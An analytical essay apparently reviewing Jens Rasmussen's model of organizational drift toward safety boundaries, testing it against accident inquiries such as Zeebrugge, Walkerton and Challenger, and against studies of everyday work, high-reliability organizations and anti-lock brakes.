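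If people do use up the whole margin, their safety depends on how easily they can recover when they start to lose control. Rasmussen called the range in which they can still recover the "recovery zone". An improvement that narrows this zone can make an activity less safe. For example, a new tyre may grip better than the old one but lose grip without warning, where the old one slid gradually and gave the driver time to slow down. A driver who has got used to going faster on the new tyre may then be in more danger than before.

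The psychologist Gerald Wilde had proposed a similar idea, risk homeostasis, in which people adjust their behaviour to keep perceived risk stable. Rasmussen thought people responded to how the car or machine behaves as they approach the limit of control, which is more concrete than a level of risk.

Safety campaigns try to change how people weigh safety against cost and effort. As a counter-gradient to the pressure for efficiency, a campaign works only while somebody keeps it up, but the pressure is a constant part of the job. For this reason, Rasmussen wrote that the struggle for a good "safety culture" will never end. Cook and Rasmussen add that such efforts are hard to sustain when everything appears to be going well. Rasmussen and Svedung were also sceptical of general campaigns because warnings that don't concern a particular hazard may amount to crying wolf, and managers under competitive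 pressure will probably ignore them.

Rasmussen's preferred remedy was to identify the boundaries of safe operation, make them visible to the people whose decisions affect them, and let those people practise working near them. This accepts that people will adapt and gives them the feedback that a driver in Paris already has. It could also save money. In 1989, Rasmussen contrasted it with "blind" operation, in which a company that can't see its limits relies on fixed, overcautious safety factors. By 1997, he was arguing that it might also be safer, because people under pressure wear down an excessive margin unpredictably and may do better close to a limit they know.

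The summary of an October 1989 World Bank workshop supports this view. It describes high-reliability organizations as having adapted to work efficiently and safely close to the boundary. But Rasmussen was one of its two editors, so it is not independent confirmation.

Rasmussen and Svedung doubted that a manager "on the run" would consult a separate risk management tool, so they wanted the safety limits to appear in the systems managers already used for costs and schedules. Staff would also need training. For example, someone who has practised recovering from a fault in a simulator knows more about the limits than someone who has only seen them on a screen.

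The main difficulty is finding the boundary. Risk analysts can often specify it for a chemical plant with well-defined barriers, but Rasmussen conceded that doing so for less structured work was still a research problem. In 1989 he had described hazard identification as more an art than a systematic science. Making the boundary visible could also lead people to work closer to it. If a screen shows that a plant has margin to spare, a manager under pressure has a reason to use it, and an error in the boundary's position then becomes more dangerous. Besides making boundaries visible, Rasmussen and Svedung's strategy called for efforts to counteract the pressures that drive decision makers toward them.

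### Three predictions

After an accident, it is easy to describe the events before it as migration toward the safety boundary. The model is more useful if it makes testable predictions, and it implies at least three.

The framework's most basic prediction is that practice changes over time. To show migration, a researcher has to measure the same practice at least twice, and preferably many times. A single finding that half the crews at a plant skip a check is not enough, because Rasmussen held that nobody follows rules to the letter, and the crews may have skipped it from the start.

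The model also predicts that practice will move toward lower cost and less effort, and will move faster where the pressure is stronger. It would count against the model if crews short of time added precautions as often as they dropped them, or if they changed their practice no faster than crews with time to spare.

Finally, practice should move back from the boundary under counter-pressure, such as a campaign or a series of inspections, and start to migrate again when the pressure stops. If practice stayed in place after a campaign ended, that would be evidence against the steady gradients in Rasmussen's diagram.

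A researcher could confirm all three and still not know how close practice had come to the safety boundary. Cook and Rasmussen acknowledge that only accidents reveal its position unambiguously. If a company cuts its costs for ten years without an accident, it is hard to tell whether it is approaching danger or getting better at its work. Even an accident shows only where the boundary was that day, given the condition of the other defences.

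Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring practice against a limit set in advance, such as the operating conditions a plant's designers assumed. They also need to measure the pressures separately from the practice. Otherwise, a defender of the model can always explain an organization that has not migrated by assuming a counter-gradient that nobody observed.

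## What accident reconstructions show

Much of the case for migration rests on the reports of official inquiries. Rasmussen and Svedung cite four disasters: the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the Chernobyl reactor accident, and the capsizing of a ferry off Zeebrugge in Belgium. They argued that pressure to cut costs in a competitive market had gradually moved each organization toward its accident, and that none of the accidents was a coincidence of independent failures. Chernobyl fits this poorly because it was a Soviet state power station with no competitors. The claim about gradual movement could still hold there if some other pressure took the market's place.

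### How to build an AcciMap

Risk analysts had long drawn accidents as cause-consequence charts. The analyst starts from a critical event, when a hazard escapes control, such as a road tanker splitting open. Its possible causes go on one side and its possible consequences on the other, with a fork wherever a person or a safety device might stop the sequence. The chart covers broken parts, slips and failed alarms, but leaves out the people who decided to send the tanker down that road.

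Rasmussen and Svedung designed the AcciMap to include the people whose ordinary decisions created the conditions for an accident. The analyst first reconstructs the course of events around the critical event, including what people on the spot did, and places it on the fifth of the map's six levels. The equipment and surroundings go on the sixth. The analyst then traces each condition that mattered to the decisions that produced it and places those decisions on the top four levels: technical and operational management, company management and local government, regulators and associations, and national government. Arrows link each decision to its effects. Numbers in the boxes refer to notes from the inquiry report, so readers can check each box's source.

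A box in an accident map shows only how a decision's side effect contributed to the accident. If a manager shortened a timetable to carry more passengers, the map shows the resulting hurry but not the reason for the change. This keeps the map readable but can make a reasonable decision look worse than it was.

The tracing has to stop somewhere, as in a search for a root cause. An AcciMap has a separate symbol for a precondition that the analyst did not pursue further, so readers can at least see where the analyst stopped.

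Rasmussen and Svedung expected remedies drawn from a single accident's map to be ad hoc. They therefore combined the maps of several similar accidents into a generic AcciMap and listed the organizations in it as the ones to study. Researchers would then interview people in those organizations about their normal work and the information they exchange.

### The ferry at Zeebrugge

The *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge for Dover on the evening of 6 March 1987 with about 459 passengers, 80 crew, 81 cars and 47 freight vehicles. The weather was good, but the bow doors, through which the vehicles had driven aboard, were still open. The ferry passed the outer mole at 18:24, took water onto its car deck as it gathered speed, and capsized four minutes later. The disaster killed 193 people.

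Rasmussen and Svedung based their AcciMap of the Zeebrugge ferry accident on the report of the British court of inquiry. Some of the conditions it shows go back to the ship's design. The ferry was designed for the route between Dover and Calais, where both berths could load its two car decks. Zeebrugge had a single-level berth, and at high tide its ramp could not reach the upper deck unless the crew lowered the bow by filling ballast tanks. Emptying the tanks was slow. A chief engineer told the company that it took about half the normal passage time and asked for stronger pumps, but a manager thought he was exaggerating. On the night of the accident, the ferry left with its bow about 0.8 metres low.

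The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The bosun, who was the last man on the car deck, told the court that closing the doors had never been part of his duty. An instruction made the officer in charge of loading responsible for seeing that the doors were secure, but officers took this to mean checking that somebody was at the controls. That evening, the second officer heard the chief officer giving orders over the radio and assumed that he had taken over the loading. The chief officer agreed that he had, but he too thought his duty was only to check that somebody was at the controls.

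The loading officer could have seen the doors close by waiting about three minutes, but normally went to the bridge so that the ship could leave at once. Ferries often reached Zeebrugge late because of tight schedules at Dover, and the company told staff in a memorandum that "sailing late out of Zeebrügge isn't on." The ferry was five minutes late that evening.

The captain saw the chief officer arrive on the bridge, but received no report about the doors and did not ask for one. Under the company's standing orders, which did not mention the doors, captains were to assume that the ship was ready for sea unless a head of department reported a problem. The company had written these orders for the Calais route. It employed one fewer deck officer on the longer Zeebrugge passage, as the regulations allowed, but did not reconsider who should do what. The captain then accelerated to 18 knots. Captains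 normally went more slowly when the bow was low, and later tests with a sister ship showed that at 18 knots the bow wave rose two metres above the lip of the car deck.

The company's ships had gone to sea with bow or stern doors open at least five times without capsizing. This time, the low bow and high speed made the open doors far more dangerous. The people responsible for the ballast pumps, the timetable and the standing orders had no reason to discuss them together.

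Most of the decisions on the map made sense to the people who made them. Using an existing ship on a new route and employing fewer officers on a passage that gives them more time to rest are both normal business. It is harder to defend the company's refusal when a captain asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. One manager asked whether the crew needed them "to tell them whether the deck storekeeper is awake and sober," and the company's reason for refusing was that anyone who left the doors open should be disciplined.

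That exchange also complicates Rasmussen's account of safety as a control problem. The captains told management about a hazard, so some information did move up the hierarchy as it should, but management failed to act on it. A company in this position needs both better reporting and managers who take such reports seriously.

### Walkerton and North Battleford

In May 2000, *E. coli* contaminated the drinking water of Walkerton, a town of 4,800 people in Ontario. Seven people died and 2,300 became ill. A public inquiry produced a 700-page report, and in 2006 Vicente and Christoffersen used it to test Rasmussen's framework.

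The inquiry found that heavy rain had washed bacteria from cattle manure into a shallow town well. For years the men who ran the waterworks had added too little chlorine and entered false readings in the log. They believed the untreated water was safe and drank it themselves. Local officials supervised them poorly, the provincial regulator didn't enforce its own requirements, and the province had cut the regulator's budget.

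Vicente and Christoffersen derived predictions from the framework and compared each with the report. They found close agreement.

| Prediction from the framework | What happened at Walkerton |
|---|---|
| Decisions at every level affect safety, and several of them contribute to an accident | Physical conditions, workers' practices, local oversight, provincial enforcement and provincial budgets all contributed |
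| People at one level cannot see how their decisions interact with those made at another | Feedback about the effects on safety was largely unavailable |
| Practice migrates over time under pressure from cost and effort, and can do so at several levels | Some of the forces behind the outbreak had been in place for 20 years |
| Defences erode gradually until some event releases the accident | The rain came when chlorination had been poor for years |

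The table's first row is a weak test, because an inquiry that examines both a government's policies and a waterworks will almost always find something wrong with each. The row on feedback is a stronger test, because the outbreak could have followed clear warnings that everyone ignored, as the managers at Zeebrugge ignored the request for lights. But men at Walkerton drank the untreated water themselves, so they can't have known how close it was to making people ill.

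Vicente and Christoffersen's test of the framework was not independent, because Vicente had already used it in his own work and Rasmussen commented on the paper. They also matched the framework to the events themselves, using a report written by people who already knew that the water had killed seven residents. Close agreement under these conditions shows that the framework can organize a complicated case, but not that another framework would have done worse.

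Ali (2004), in *A socio-ecological autopsy of the E. coli O157:H7 outbreak in Walkerton, Ontario*, read the same outbreak differently. He objected that official public health investigations tend to leave out the social and political context of such disasters. Popular accounts, by contrast, concentrate on particular people and politicians and give little attention to ecology. Rasmussen's hierarchy includes the social and political context, but it has only one level for the physical world. An analyst who uses it may therefore describe the budget cuts in detail and treat the cattle, the soil and the bacterium as background.

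In *Sociotechnical systems, risk management, and public health*, Woo and Vicente (2003) compared Walkerton with North Battleford, another Canadian town, where the parasite *Cryptosporidium parvum* contaminated the drinking water in April 2001. Chlorine kills *E. coli* but has little effect on *Cryptosporidium*, which a waterworks mainly has to filter out, so different physical defences mattered in the two towns. Woo and Vicente still found that both outbreaks came from interactions among all levels of the system. Using one framework makes the two accidents comparable, but adding a town with the same financial pressures and no outbreak would have made the test stronger.

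A later review, *The big picture on accident causation* (2020), combined 23 published AcciMap analyses into a single map with 5,587 contributory factors, about 240 per analysis. With so many factors, an analyst is likely to find a budget cut or a production target among them. According to *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?* (2019), a review of research since 1990, AcciMap and similar methods are meant to identify interacting factors from across a whole sociotechnical system. When analysts using these methods report causes at every level, the result is therefore partly due to the choice of method.

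### Vaughan, Snook and Dekker

Other researchers studied different accidents and also described a slow movement toward danger, but they disagreed with Rasmussen about what drives it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. Hot gas had escaped through O-rings, the rubber seals between segments of a booster rocket. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) recounts that engineers had seen erosion of the main seals on 14 of the 24 earlier missions, including nine of the last ten. NASA classed the seals as a component whose failure would probably destroy the vehicle or kill its crew. This classification should have prevented a launch, but NASA repeatedly waived the constraint because earlier flights had succeeded.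 A manager later recalled the conclusion that there was "no significant difference in risk from previous launches."

Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. People accept a departure from the standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the standard for judging the next one. On the evening before the launch, engineers warned that the seals might not work at the forecast temperature of about −1 °C. They had too little data to show how the seals behaved below 12 °C, but their superiors did not see this as a reason to wait, because they had come to treat a lack of evidence that the seals would fail as evidence that they were safe.

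Vaughan also describes cost and schedule pressure, but she puts more weight on how people interpret what they see. In Rasmussen's model, a crew changes how it works because the new way is cheaper or easier, whereas people at NASA looked at increasingly worrying damage and judged it acceptable. NASA's pattern is closer to the marginal creep that Cook and Rasmussen later described. Reducing the pressure might therefore not be enough, because staff who have learned to see damage as normal may go on doing so when they have time and money.

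Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organizational researcher, studied an accident in which the drift had little to do with money. On 14 April 1994, two American fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters and helicopters belonged to the same operation, and an American radar aircraft was supposed to control both. Snook found that the rules assumed close coordination among the units. The units had rarely needed it for most of the previous three years, so each had adapted the rules to its own tasks. Helicopters, for instance, regularly entered the area before fighters had checked it for enemy aircraft. On the day of the accident the units did depend on one another, but each acted as though the others were still following the original rules.

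Snook called this practical drift. The effort gradient could explain some of it, since each unit did what was convenient. But in Snook's account, the danger comes from the units' practices diverging. Each practice might have been safe if everyone had known about it and adopted it. A diagram with a single operating point moving toward a single boundary cannot show this divergence.

Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, extended the idea in his book *Drift into Failure*, applying it to sub-prime lending and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill as well as to aircraft accidents. In his account, much as in Rasmussen's, organizations pursue success with limited resources and conflicting goals, and a series of small, everyday decisions eventually produces a huge breakdown. But Dekker treats drift as a property of complex systems, in which small changes can have disproportionate effects, and he objects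 to analyses that look for a broken part or a person to hold accountable.

If drift can come from any set of small decisions in any complex organization, it is hard to say what an organization that isn't drifting would look like. Rasmussen's gradients at least suggest what to measure, such as budgets, schedules and the effort a precaution takes.

One of Dekker's cases does include measurements. In January 2000, an Alaska Airlines jet crashed off California after a jackscrew, part of the mechanism that controls the angle of the tailplane, had worn out for lack of grease. The manufacturer had originally recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours. By the time of the crash, the airline was greasing it about every 2,550 hours. The interval had grown in steps over many years, and each new interval was only modestly longer than the one before.

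### Thirty-three studies of normalization

Vaughan's concept spread to hospitals, railways, oil rigs and fire services. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 and found 33 relevant studies. They left out papers that discussed only the shuttle disasters.

The studies contain many examples of the migration Rasmussen described. Clinicians disconnect monitors before patients have fully emerged from anaesthesia to free the operating room sooner. Firefighters skip safety checks before entering damaged buildings. Train drivers running late interpret cautionary signals less strictly, and on some journeys drive under continuous warnings.

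Sedlar and colleagues sorted the explanations into seven themes: risk normalization, production pressure, the design of procedures and workplaces, leadership, culture, a lack of negative consequences, and the response to early warnings. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare studies. Risk normalization, in which people become less sensitive to a danger, appeared in only three of those 14 but in eight of the nine energy and process industry studies. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that doctors and nurses may be less open about becoming less sensitive to risk because medicine so strongly emphasizes individual responsibility. Alternatively, time pressure alone may explain many shortcuts in hospitals, even when staff are still alert to the risk.

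These figures count how often writers mentioned a theme and do not measure how strongly it affects what people do. Of the 33 studies, 21 used secondary data, and many were conceptual articles or case studies. One researcher coded them all. Sedlar and colleagues call their model preliminary and untested and ask for experiments and direct observation.

The search also made disagreement unlikely, because it looked for papers that used phrases such as "normalization of deviance," and most people who use that phrase think it explains something. A study of a hospital whose staff had taken the same shortcut for ten years without harm would probably use other words. Some of the included papers do hint at such cases. One, on the oil and gas industry, states that shortcuts rarely cause serious safety problems and often help a company reach its targets.

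### The organizations that did not have an accident

Rasmussen objected to "human error" as an explanation because investigators who look for a broken rule will almost always find one. The same objection applies to migration. Researchers chose Zeebrugge, Walkerton and *Challenger* because they ended in disaster. If cost pressure and loosened practice are common everywhere, investigators will find them in nearly every inquiry, whether or not they contribute to accidents.

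Suppose that an industry has 1,000 plants and ten major accidents in a decade, and that inquiries find a history of loosened maintenance at nine of the ten. If 900 of the 1,000 plants loosened their maintenance, we would expect nine of the accidents to occur at those plants by chance. If only 600 did, their accident rate was 1.5%, six times the 0.25% rate at the other plants. The ten inquiry reports would read the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require examining maintenance at the plants that had no major accident.

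Knowing the outcome also affects how an analyst reads the history of an organization that did have an accident. Rasmussen and Svedung acknowledge that people's separate activities may have no functional connection until an accident links them. In the years before the capsizing, captains at the ferry company complained that ships were carrying up to 250 excess passengers and that nobody could read the draught (how deep a ship sits in the water) properly. They also complained about staffing, since 30 different deck officers had served on the *Herald* in little more than three months. The request for indicator lights was one memorandum among these. Its importance was obvious after the accident, but a manager in 1986 had less reason to single it out. Even so, the company could have installed the lights without predicting a disaster.

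Other theories can explain some of the same accidents as migration. Sedlar and colleagues mention the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that failures in highly complex systems are probably unavoidable because their parts can interact in so many ways. In Perrow's account, an organization could have such an accident even if its practices had not migrated.

The Dutch safety researcher John Stoop went further and called for abandoning the idea of drift. In *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018), he argues that an investigator who speaks of drift assumes that somebody departed from an optimal way of working defined in advance. He calls the notion "mystifying" and says it leaves out engineering design principles, democratic participation and the economic reasons organizations have for optimizing their work. The charge of assuming an optimal method fits loose uses of the word, including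 some in the literature on deviance. It does not fit Rasmussen well, since he denied that there was one correct sequence of acts and made economic pressure central to his model. Stoop's point about design is harder to dismiss, because lights on the bridge at Zeebrugge would have reduced the danger whatever the officers' habits had become.

Dekker addresses hindsight bias by reconstructing what each person knew and wanted at the time, so that the decision makes sense from that person's point of view. This protects people from unfair blame, but the analyst still has only cases that ended badly, however good the reconstruction. Rasmussen and Svedung could answer that they never meant an AcciMap to prove a theory. That is a fair defence of the method, but it also means that even many AcciMaps together should not count as proof of migration.

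A better reply would be to recognize drift before an accident. *In Search of a Method* (Schaap, 2022), a student thesis at Lund University, proposes a way to do this. The researcher picks one process in an organization and records, phase by phase, what changed, why the change seemed necessary and what effect it had. Because nobody yet knows whether an accident will follow, the researcher cannot select only the changes that led to one. For the same reason, the record alone can't show that the changes are dangerous.

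### Which predictions the cases can support

Accident cases are most useful for testing the prediction that practice changes over time, provided that somebody recorded the practice before the accident. In the jackscrew case, the maintenance intervals existed on paper years before the crash. For the shuttle programme, Sedlar and colleagues cite a study that counted the anomalies reported on each mission and found that reports declined as flights accumulated before the two shuttle disasters. The researchers thought engineers had probably stopped reporting familiar problems. Engineers may instead have fixed the problems, but they had not fixed the foam that broke off the fuel tank and fatally damaged the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Crews and engineers had seen foam come loose on at least 30 earlier missions, and months before the accident NASA had downgraded it from an in-flight anomaly to an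 "action item."

Many inquiries have no such series. The collision of two trains near Clapham Junction in London in December 1988, which killed 35 people, is another of Rasmussen and Svedung's cases. A technician rewiring a signal had left an old wire connected, and the signal failed to stop a train. He did not cut back and secure old wires as the procedure required, and nobody did the separate wire count that would have revealed the mistake. But he had worked in much the same way throughout his 16 years in the job, which he had learned by watching others. The practice may have deteriorated before he arrived, or it may never have matched the procedure, and investigators cannot tell which from a single observation.

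Evidence on the direction of movement is weaker. The pressure at Zeebrugge and the habit of leaving the car deck early are both well documented, and it is reasonable to connect them. But to test whether practice moves faster under stronger pressure, a researcher would need to compare the ferry with others on easier schedules to see whether their officers waited for the doors.

The evidence for the prediction about counter-pressure is limited to a few suggestive cases. According to one conceptual paper in Sedlar and colleagues' review, departures from procedure often grow with the time since the last incident. A presidential commission investigated the loss of *Challenger* very publicly, yet NASA had come to accept another known defect by 2003. At British Rail, three signal failures in 1985 led to what Rasmussen and Svedung call a "brief flurry of paper work" and a new team, without adequate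 resources, to raise the standard of testing. In 1987, the engineer responsible for testing received an instruction to carry out wire counts but only glanced at it. There is little sign that this counter-pressure ever reached the people doing the wiring, so the case cannot show whether practice would have slipped back afterwards.

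## What studies of everyday work and added protection show

Researchers can watch people at work take shortcuts, or refuse to, on days when nothing goes wrong, and see whether the pressures in Rasmussen's model explain what they do. They can also give people better protection and check whether it makes them safer.

### A hospital with every bed full

Cook and Rasmussen describe a large American hospital where one patient's late ride home delayed surgery. Near the end of a routine operation, a nurse rang the recovery room to say that patient A was coming. The recovery room was full, so A had to wait. Patient B, who should have gone straight to intensive care, was in one of its places. Patient C was in the intensive care bed that B needed, although C was well enough for an ordinary ward. Patient D was in the ward bed that C needed, ready to leave but waiting for a relative to drive him home.

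The hospital had no slack left to absorb the delay and stayed that way for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators coped by matching the time an operation should end with the time another patient should leave. Senior managers began to decide from moment to moment which operations could start and who got which bed, and they asked staff directly about individual patients. The hospital also created a nursing post to manage all its beds centrally.

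Scheduling operations to match expected discharges uses every bed, but it leaves no allowance for a late discharge or a patient who gets worse. In one case, a surgical team had to cancel an operation after the patient was under anaesthetic. The team had counted on an intensive care bed whose occupant was about to leave, but that patient got worse. Starting before a bed was free had become routine. This looks like marginal creep that was noticeable without an accident, though Cook and Rasmussen don't report how often teams had started early in previous years.

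Staff in a full hospital also have reasons to hide spare capacity. A unit that reports an empty bed gets another patient, and its work is already harder than usual because it has moved its healthiest patients out. Cook and Rasmussen write that staff may claim a bed is still being "cleaned", or exaggerate how ill their patients are to get more nurses. They may also keep a patient who is ready for the ward in intensive care, to save the bed for someone whose surgery they have already planned.

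Each of these tricks helps the unit that uses it but prolongs the shortage. If ten units each hold back one bed, the hospital has to delay operations while ten beds are empty. A central bed manager can't easily correct this, because she depends on the same units to tell her which beds are free. Cook and Rasmussen see hidden beds as a sign that staff disagree about how close the hospital is to its limits.

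The case supports Rasmussen's claim that reasonable local decisions can combine to make a whole organization less safe. It is weaker evidence about the safety boundary, because Cook and Rasmussen report no injury and chose the example to illustrate their model.

### Where practice comes to rest

People also depart from procedure when there is no crisis. *Theory of Safety-Related Violations of System Barriers* (Polet, Vanderhaegen and Wieringa, 2002) describes how workers wash the rolls of an industrial printing press. A roll must be clean all the way round before the next job, but workers can reach only part of it at a time. The designer's procedure requires them to put on rubber gloves, press the emergency stop, and wipe and dry the part they can see. They must then release the stop, turn the roll a little and repeat.

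Polet and colleagues found that washing the roll with bare hands while it was turning saved 90 seconds, or 57% of the time, which implies a reduction from about 160 seconds to 70. The roll came out just as clean, so nobody could tell from the printing that the worker had taken a shortcut. But the worker was exposed to a harsh solvent and could crush a hand.

Polet and colleagues explain such choices by comparing the shortcut with the prescribed method at each moment. They use a function *f* for the severity of the worker's situation, which covers both workload and danger, and calculate the difference:

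*D* = *f*(shortcut) − *f*(prescribed method)

If *D* is negative, the shortcut has a benefit. If *D* is positive but below a threshold *T*, the shortcut has a cost, such as the effort of removing a guard. If *D* is above *T*, the shortcut has a deficit, such as an injury. The worker's overall preference depends on the total benefit, cost and possible deficit over the whole job. Polet and colleagues don't specify how workers weigh the three, so the theory is a framework for comparing shortcuts but can't yet predict how often people will take them.

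Rasmussen's effort gradient helps to explain why some protections last longer than others. A worker has to dismantle part of the machine to get past a bolted guard, whereas ignoring a sign or a rule about gloves takes almost no effort. In their field observations, Polet and colleagues found that workers generally bypassed signs and rules more often than physical guards.

The theory is less clear about how far danger deters people. Polet and colleagues used their own judgement to rate how likely workers were to take a shortcut under eight combinations of benefit, cost and possible deficit. For three of the four combinations with a high benefit, they could not determine the outcome and assumed the worst.

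Polet and Vanderhaegen also worked with René Amalberti, a French physician and safety researcher, on what they called "border-line tolerated conditions of use". These are ways of working that fall outside the range designers considered safe but that workers and managers come to accept. In their account, practice settles at a balance between higher production, personal advantages such as less effort, and a feeling that the risk is under control. The French safety institute INRS developed a similar idea, "limit activities tolerated by usage", from its own analyses of work. It traced these activities partly to designers, whose technical and safety measures did not cover every situation operators had to handle while meeting a production target.

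If practice reflects this kind of balance, it should move away from the procedure and then stop, whereas Rasmussen's two gradients alone would keep pushing it further away. A press worker who has already saved 90 seconds has little to gain from saving another five, and he can see the roll turning next to his fingers. The press study compares methods but doesn't follow them over time, so it can't show whether practice levelled off after the first shortcut.

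Even if practice does settle, it may settle somewhere unsafe. The press worker's sense of control has some basis, because he can see the main danger. A technician who leaves a standby pump switched off may feel just as much in control, although the danger is hidden. In such cases, practice could settle beyond the safety boundary.

The balance can also shift if managers allow less time between print jobs, which makes the 90 seconds more valuable. *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?* applies Amalberti's ideas to hospitals and argues that staff may return to good practice when pressure eases, but that long periods of pressure entrench their workarounds.

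Evidence from hospitals supports part of this account. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* describes research at two highly regarded children's hospitals, where staff reported breaking the rules for giving medicines more often in emergencies than in routine work. Reported violations did not differ significantly between the hospitals. Tolerated violations therefore seem common even in good hospitals, as Rasmussen expected. But people may under-report their own violations, and an emergency can make it sensible to skip a step.

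The type of unit had an influence as well as pressure. In routine work, staff on the haematology, oncology and transplant units were more likely than those on other units to break the rule about checking a patient's identity. This may be because many of these patients stay for a long time and the staff know them. If so, the check takes effort and staff hardly ever learn anything new from it, much as with the precautions that Rasmussen found operators neglecting in 1969.

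### Aircraft carriers that kept their margins

Some organizations seem to resist these pressures. In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control, a Californian electricity grid and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reported that the carriers performed very well under conditions that should have made accidents likely. Aircraft took off and landed at short intervals on a crowded, moving deck, and much of the crew was young and inexperienced. About half the officers left each year, and almost the entire crew changed every 40 months.

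Rochlin and colleagues expected this turnover to do harm, and it did cause confusion and slow down learning. But it also forced the crew to train people constantly. Nearly everyone was learning one job and teaching another, so they kept having to explain and defend their routines to newcomers. Rochlin and colleagues thought that stable, unchallenging work can make people less vigilant, and that a carrier was never stable enough for this to happen.

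Training alone does not explain the result, since the technician at Clapham had also learned his job from colleagues and had picked up unsafe practices from them. Carriers had some protection against passing on one crew's bad habits because experienced petty officers moved between similar ships and many officers had served on other carriers. They could compare what they saw with how other crews worked.

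The Navy also gave even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck the authority, and the duty, to halt flight operations at once if he saw a reason to. His superiors might later criticize his judgement, but they didn't punish him for being wrong and often praised him publicly if he was right. A sailor who saw danger could therefore act without waiting for a superior to decide. On the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, by contrast, the captain assumed the ship was ready unless someone told him otherwise.

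The carriers' organization changed with the work. Rasmussen describes three structures that the Berkeley group identified: the formal hierarchy of ranks, one for periods of intense flying and one for emergencies. During intense flying, duties overlapped heavily, so one person could catch another's mistake. Rochlin and colleagues found that officers planned the next day's flights largely by arguing over the competing needs of training, maintenance and the mission, although the Navy is formally a strict hierarchy.

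The crews were cautious about changing equipment and procedures. Operators of sophisticated radar wrote down data with grease pencils, and sailors manually set and checked the indicators for the cables that stop landing aircraft. Crews usually changed a proven method only after some unit had shown in the field that a new one was better. While training for a deployment, they kept the safety and reliability requirements fixed and used their remaining time to become faster and more capable. In Rasmussen's terms, they faced constant pressure for efficiency but did not let it reduce their safety margin.

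Budget cuts could still reduce that margin. The Navy saved money by cutting two weeks from the training period of one carrier that Rochlin and colleagues followed. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea, and the researchers saw that the risks to people and equipment were higher. The crew passed, but the referees had adapted their evaluation to compensate. Rasmussen's cost gradient would predict this loss of margin, and the change in evaluation resembles a marginal boundary moving outwards. However, the officers and crew were openly unhappy with their performance, so they had not yet come to see it as normal.

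Some of these practices are easier to copy than others. Constant training and overlapping duties need extra people and time, and a hospital that paid for them would move closer to the boundary of economic failure. Managers who let anyone stop the work must accept delays when somebody stops it unnecessarily, so this practice costs more than it appears to. To adopt it, a ferry company that told its staff that sailing late "isn't on" would have had to accept late sailings as well as change its rules.

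Outside pressure may be even harder for an organization to create by itself. Cook and Rasmussen point out that high-reliability organizations are usually closely regulated, as commercial aviation and nuclear power are in the United States. A regulator can stop a company from gaining an advantage by dropping a precaution its competitors keep. Most of an aircraft carrier's crew also live and work alongside the hazard, whereas the directors of a chemical company may be hundreds of miles from the plant.

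The Berkeley researchers selected organizations by outcome, as in accident reconstructions, so their studies can't show whether less reliable organizations lacked the same practices. Rochlin and colleagues also wrote as guests of the Navy, in a Navy journal, and described their findings as preliminary. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original studies examined parts of larger organizations. A carrier's flight deck may be exceptionally reliable even if its weapons handling, or the Navy as a whole, is not.

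The same book describes an army gun drill that included a step nobody could explain. A veteran of the First World War eventually recognized that the soldier performing it was "holding the horses", which were no longer there. The book suggests that high-reliability organizations probably keep obsolete routines too, so a practice can go unchanged for decades without making anyone safer.

Reliability can also disappear much faster than migration would suggest. In 2001, the submarine USS *Greeneville* struck a Japanese ship off Hawaii. Two crew members did not question their commanding officer's actions, although their jobs required them to. According to the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003), the submarine went from a high-reliability to a low-reliability organization within hours. The crew's habits may already have weakened unnoticed, but if they had not, the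 case fits the sudden movement in Cook and Rasmussen's model better than years of gradual change.

### Anti-lock brakes and the level of risk

An organization that can't reproduce a carrier's discipline might buy better protection instead. Research on road traffic gives some idea of how much of the added safety people keep. Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. They showed clear advantages in closed-track tests, so researchers could ask whether drivers on ordinary roads kept the extra safety or offset it by driving less carefully.

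According to Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, people keep the risk they perceive stable, so they respond to added protection by taking more risk. If a safer car makes driving feel less risky, for example, they drive faster or brake later until it feels as risky as before. The theory predicts that accident rates will fall permanently only if people come to accept less risk, for instance because they are rewarded for driving carefully.

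In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, German researchers tested this prediction while anti-lock brakes were still uncommon. They hypothesized that the brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run, because they make a car safer without changing how much risk its driver accepts. They compared Munich taxis with and without anti-lock brakes in real traffic under controlled conditions. The test was demanding because taxi drivers spend all day in traffic and have plenty of time to learn what a car can do.

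AutoSpies, a website for car enthusiasts, summarizes this study and a similar one in Oslo. It reports that drivers with anti-lock brakes took greater risks, but that the difference in collision rates was not statistically significant. It concludes that the brakes may do more harm than good, which does not follow from these results. If taxis without the brakes had 100 accidents and a similar number of taxis with them had 90, the brakes might have prevented a tenth of the accidents, but chance alone often produces a gap of that size. The findings are consistent with Wilde's theory, but also with a modest benefit from the brakes.

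According to Purdue News, American researchers reached the stronger conclusion that drivers had changed their behaviour enough to cancel the modest benefits of airbags and anti-lock brakes. They followed the same drivers in the state of Washington for five years from 1992, as both features were becoming common. Tracking the same people reduces the risk of confusing the effect of the equipment with differences between the people who buy it. But the researchers had to infer the change in behaviour from accident and vehicle records.

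When the US road safety agency NHTSA measured behaviour directly, it found that anti-lock brakes had no significant effect on drivers' speed, steering, overtaking or distance from the car in front. Drivers spent one month with anti-lock brakes and one month with conventional brakes, in cars fitted with recording instruments. A month may be too short for people to adapt to a new brake, especially if they seldom need to brake hard.

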